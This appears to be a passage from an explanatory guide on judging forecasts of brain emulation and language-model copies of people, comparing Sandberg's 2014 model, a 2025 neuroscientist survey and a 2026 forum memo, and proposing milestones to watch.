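Armstrong and Sotala's best-known result, that experts' predictions looked no different from other people's, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explains that they seem to have misread a column in their spreadsheet. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, but they took it to show whether the forecaster was an expert. As a result, some people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction.

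AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* includes Armstrong's new analysis, in which 54% of predictions by researchers working specifically on human-level AI fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers, 47% among futurists and 13% among everyone else. The groups are small, but the pattern makes sense, because people who expect success soon are more likely to choose to work on human-level AI. The company's date of 2040 is 14 years away, so it falls in the same popular range. That is a reason to ask how the company arrived at the date, though it doesn't make the date wrong.

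### Step 4: compare it with similar projects

Different parts of a project may need to be compared with different past projects. Sandberg compares scanning a human brain to sequencing the human genome, which took about a decade once it was properly under way. He finds no comparison for turning the scan into a working program. He points out that nobody will know which past projects this work resembles until much of it is done, and by then the comparison will be little use for forecasting.

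The closest comparison for a copy built from a language model is the record of earlier copies. The interview simulations improved by about two points on the normalised scale between 2024 and 2026, so a company that promises much faster progress should explain what it will do differently.

### Step 5: check the speaker's interests

A company that sells digital copies or a laboratory that needs funding benefits from an early date, even if the date proves wrong. A critic whose field competes for the same money may benefit from a late one. Such an interest doesn't make a forecast false, but it matters a great deal when the date rests on the speaker's judgement, and little when other people can check every step of the reasoning.

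A forecaster's reputation can also mislead. Armstrong and colleagues suggest imagining that the same prediction came from someone else, such as the Archbishop of Canterbury or the investor Warren Buffett. If it then seems less convincing, the reader was probably relying on the forecaster's reputation.

### Step 6: name the next milestone and when it is due

Few people want to wait until 2040 to find out whether the company was right, so the reader should ask what it expects to have achieved by, say, 2030. Suppose the reader thinks the company's schedule is equally likely to be sound or hopeless, and that a sound schedule would meet its 2030 milestone 80% of the time and a hopeless one 20%. If the company misses the milestone, the chance that its schedule is sound falls to

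(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 20%

If the company meets the milestone, the chance rises to 80%. A milestone that the company would reach even if its schedule were hopeless, such as releasing a better chatbot, would barely change the reader's opinion.

Readers can check Schons's schedule for brain emulation because it depends on researchers succeeding with a small brain first. If there is still no good emulation of a fly or a young fish by the mid-2030s, the late-2040s date for a human should move back, even if microscopes have become cheaper.

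### Three forecasts of brain emulation

Three published forecasts of human brain emulation differ by decades, mostly because they use different assumptions and definitions of success.

Sandberg built his 2014 forecast around four conditions: enough computing power, enough money to buy it, a way to scan a whole human brain in sufficient detail, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a program. He didn't know when any of these would be in place, so he used a Monte Carlo method, in which a computer generated 100,000 possible futures by choosing each unknown at random from a range he thought plausible.

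In each future, the model chose how much detail an emulation needs, usually something close to the detailed electrical behaviour of neurons, and a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion. It extended the past growth of computing power along a curve that eventually flattens, and found the year when the budget would buy a large enough machine. Serious work on scanning began at a random time in the next 30 years and typically took about a decade. The time for the neuroscience varied much more widely, with a standard deviation of 30 years. Emulation arrived when the last requirement did:

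arrival date = latest of (hardware date, scanning date, neuroscience date)

Of the futures in which emulation arrived, 25% had it by 2053, 50% by 2064 and 75% by 2080. Only 2.4% had it before 2040.

In the other 20% of the futures, computers never became powerful enough. If these count as failures, the chance of emulation by 2064 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. Sandberg also ran the model with older data on computing power. The median moved five years earlier, to 2059, but the share of futures in which emulation ever arrived fell from 80% to 49%. Someone who saw only the two medians would think the second forecast was more optimistic.

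Hardware was the last requirement to arrive in 56% of the successful futures, and scanning in only 8%. Emulation researchers now mostly worry about a shortage of experimental data, so a new version of the model would probably need different inputs. Sandberg describes the inputs as his guesses and recommends treating the results with a lot of caution. The advantage of his model is that anyone who disagrees with a guess can change it and see how the date changes.

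Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed neuroscientists instead. Between August and October 2024, they received responses from 312 people, of whom 33 specialised in how the brain stores memories and 279 had presented work at a computational neuroscience conference. Only 12% of the specialists they reached and 7% of the others responded, and about a quarter of those who started the survey did not finish it.

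The survey defined an emulation as a digital brain that copies the original's internal causes so closely that its behaviour would be "indistinguishable from the biological version on which it was based". It then asked by which year there would have been an emulation of at least one worm, one mouse and one human, and had respondents give the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident. The median answers were:

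| Animal | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

These dates are less exact than they look, because respondents had to choose from a list that went from 2095 straight to 2125, then to 2150, 2200 and "Never". Someone who expected a human emulation in 2112 would have had to answer 2125.

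Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues also asked whether researchers could in theory emulate one animal's brain, including its long-term memories, from a detailed map of that brain and recordings from other members of its species. The median respondent gave this a 40% chance. With recordings from the same animal, the figure rose to 62%. The fast route to a human emulation depends on a map of a dead brain being enough, and many neuroscientists doubt that it would be.

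The survey is a much better guide to what these neuroscientists think than to when anyone will emulate a human brain. The respondents had never seen an emulation succeed, and some described their answers as "wild speculation". The researchers also have an interest in the result. Zeleznikow-Johnston has written a book in favour of abolishing death, and Kendziorra works for a foundation concerned with biostasis, the preservation of people in the hope of reviving them later. A finding that human emulation is possible but a century away would suit anyone who recommends preservation. However, the dates came from the respondents, and the invitation told them only that the survey was about the neuroscience of memory.

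A 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, gives two estimates for human emulation, depending on whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI here means AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. Without AGI, the memo puts emulation in the mid-2040s at the earliest. If AGI arrived tomorrow, emulation would still take about a year or more. The author expects AGI within 20 years, probably within five to ten, and therefore before emulation.

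The memo's mid-2040s date is not independent support for Schons's estimate, because the memo quotes that estimate, agrees with it, and relies mainly on the report by Zanichelli's group, which he led. The author also used the language model Claude extensively for the writing and the rough calculations.

| Forecast | What counts as success | What the date assumes | Date for a human |
|---|---|---|---|
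| Sandberg, 2014 | a running emulation of a human brain | emulation arrives eventually | 50% by 2064 |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2025 | behaviour indistinguishable from the original's | nothing, as respondents could answer "Never" | 50% by about 2125 |
| *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, 2026 | probably a generic brain that runs for a few seconds | no AGI | mid-2040s at the earliest |

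The forecasts disagree less than their dates suggest, because the memo gives an earliest date and the others give medians. The memo also has the easiest target and the survey the hardest, so we would expect the survey's date to be the latest even if everyone agreed about the science. Counting Sandberg's failed futures would also move his median somewhat later, to between 2064 and 2080. There is probably still disagreement about how hard the neuroscience is, since Sandberg's model assumes the problem can be solved, while many of the survey's respondents doubt that existing methods could preserve enough information.

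None of the three is a forecast for behaviour-accurate simulation by other means, such as language models.

### Whether AI will do the research faster

Forecasters increasingly argue that AI will bring all these dates forward by doing the research itself. The argument is strongest for analysis and modelling. In one sample of human cortex, experts spent over 3.5 hours per neuron correcting the software's tracing mistakes. At that rate, correcting a whole brain would take about 300 billion hours. The memo's author expects AGI to remove this bottleneck entirely. Narrower AI systems already help. Google's tracing software has greatly reduced the checking, a 2026 model of the mouse visual cortex used deep learning to fit its parameters, and an AI interviewer collected the two-hour life stories for the interview study. These examples show that AI saves work on particular tasks, but not how much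 sooner a whole project would finish.

Other steps depend on chemistry and living cells. The memo gives a schedule for what would happen after AGI arrived:

| Step | Time | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Learn how neurons respond and change | 3–12 months | each batch of cells takes 1–3 months to mature |
| Test the method on mice | 2–4 months | each failure means another scan |
| Scan and reconstruct a human brain | 2–4 months | preparing the tissue takes several weeks |

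The steps mostly have to happen in order, so together they would take seven to 20 months. Even a one-year scan would need about 16,000 microscopes, and a three-month scan would need about four times as many.

AI might find ways around some of these limits. It could simulate molecules inside neurons instead of waiting for cells to grow, although according to the memo, each measurement currently costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much by simulation as by experiment. AI could also conceivably invent a fundamentally better scanner. The memo's author doubts that even a superintelligence could do this, because the scanner would have to extract an enormous amount of detail from deep inside the brain, but admits to not having tried very hard to think of alternatives.

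The schedule also ends too early, because a few months of tests on mice would not show whether a copy of a person stays accurate for ten years. Most proposed emulations leave out how synapses change with experience, and the memo suggests that such an emulation might behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes. If its builders included these changes but got the rules slightly wrong, the copy might be recognisable at first and then drift, as a person's mood and learning can change after years on a drug.

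The time needed to follow volunteers limits how quickly the language-model route can progress, too. Suppose a project needs nine years of analysis and modelling and six years of recording volunteers. If AI made the analysis and modelling ten times faster, the project would take 6.9 years instead of 15. Even if AI did that part instantly, the project would still take six years.

Researchers can avoid some of this waiting by using old records, such as those of the German panel. AI could also choose the questions that best distinguish rival models of a person, so a shorter recording would be enough. When the simulation is built on a language model, progress in AI improves it directly, although newer models have so far become much better at matching groups than at telling individuals apart.

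AI is therefore most likely to bring dates forward at the group and questionnaire levels, where much of the data already exists and a test takes weeks. Anyone who relies on faster research for a lifelong simulation should add up how long the steps AI can't shorten will take. The project would need at least that long, even if AI did everything else instantly.

### Milestones to watch

There are no agreed thresholds for the four levels. These would be reasonable ones, on questions and records that the model can't have seen:

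- Group level: simulated averages come within 3 percentage points of a human survey overall and within 5 for every large subgroup, and simulated experimental effects are between 0.8 and 1.25 times the real ones. Pew's twins are far from the first threshold and Park's simulations far from the second.
- Questionnaire level: on unfamiliar questions and in games for real money, the correlation between people reaches 90% of the highest value that the noise in their answers allows. If that value is 0.71, for example, the threshold is about 0.64. The Columbia twins averaged 0.197.
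- Everyday level: over a month of recorded life, the simulation predicts a person's choices at least as well as her partner does. After a week of messages from both, partners pick out the real person no more than 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.
- Lifelong level: a simulation built from records at least ten years old, and told what has happened to the person since, matches her present answers at least 95% as well as she repeats them over two weeks. If she repeats 80% of them and 65% are the same as ten years ago, a program that only copied her old answers would score 81%.
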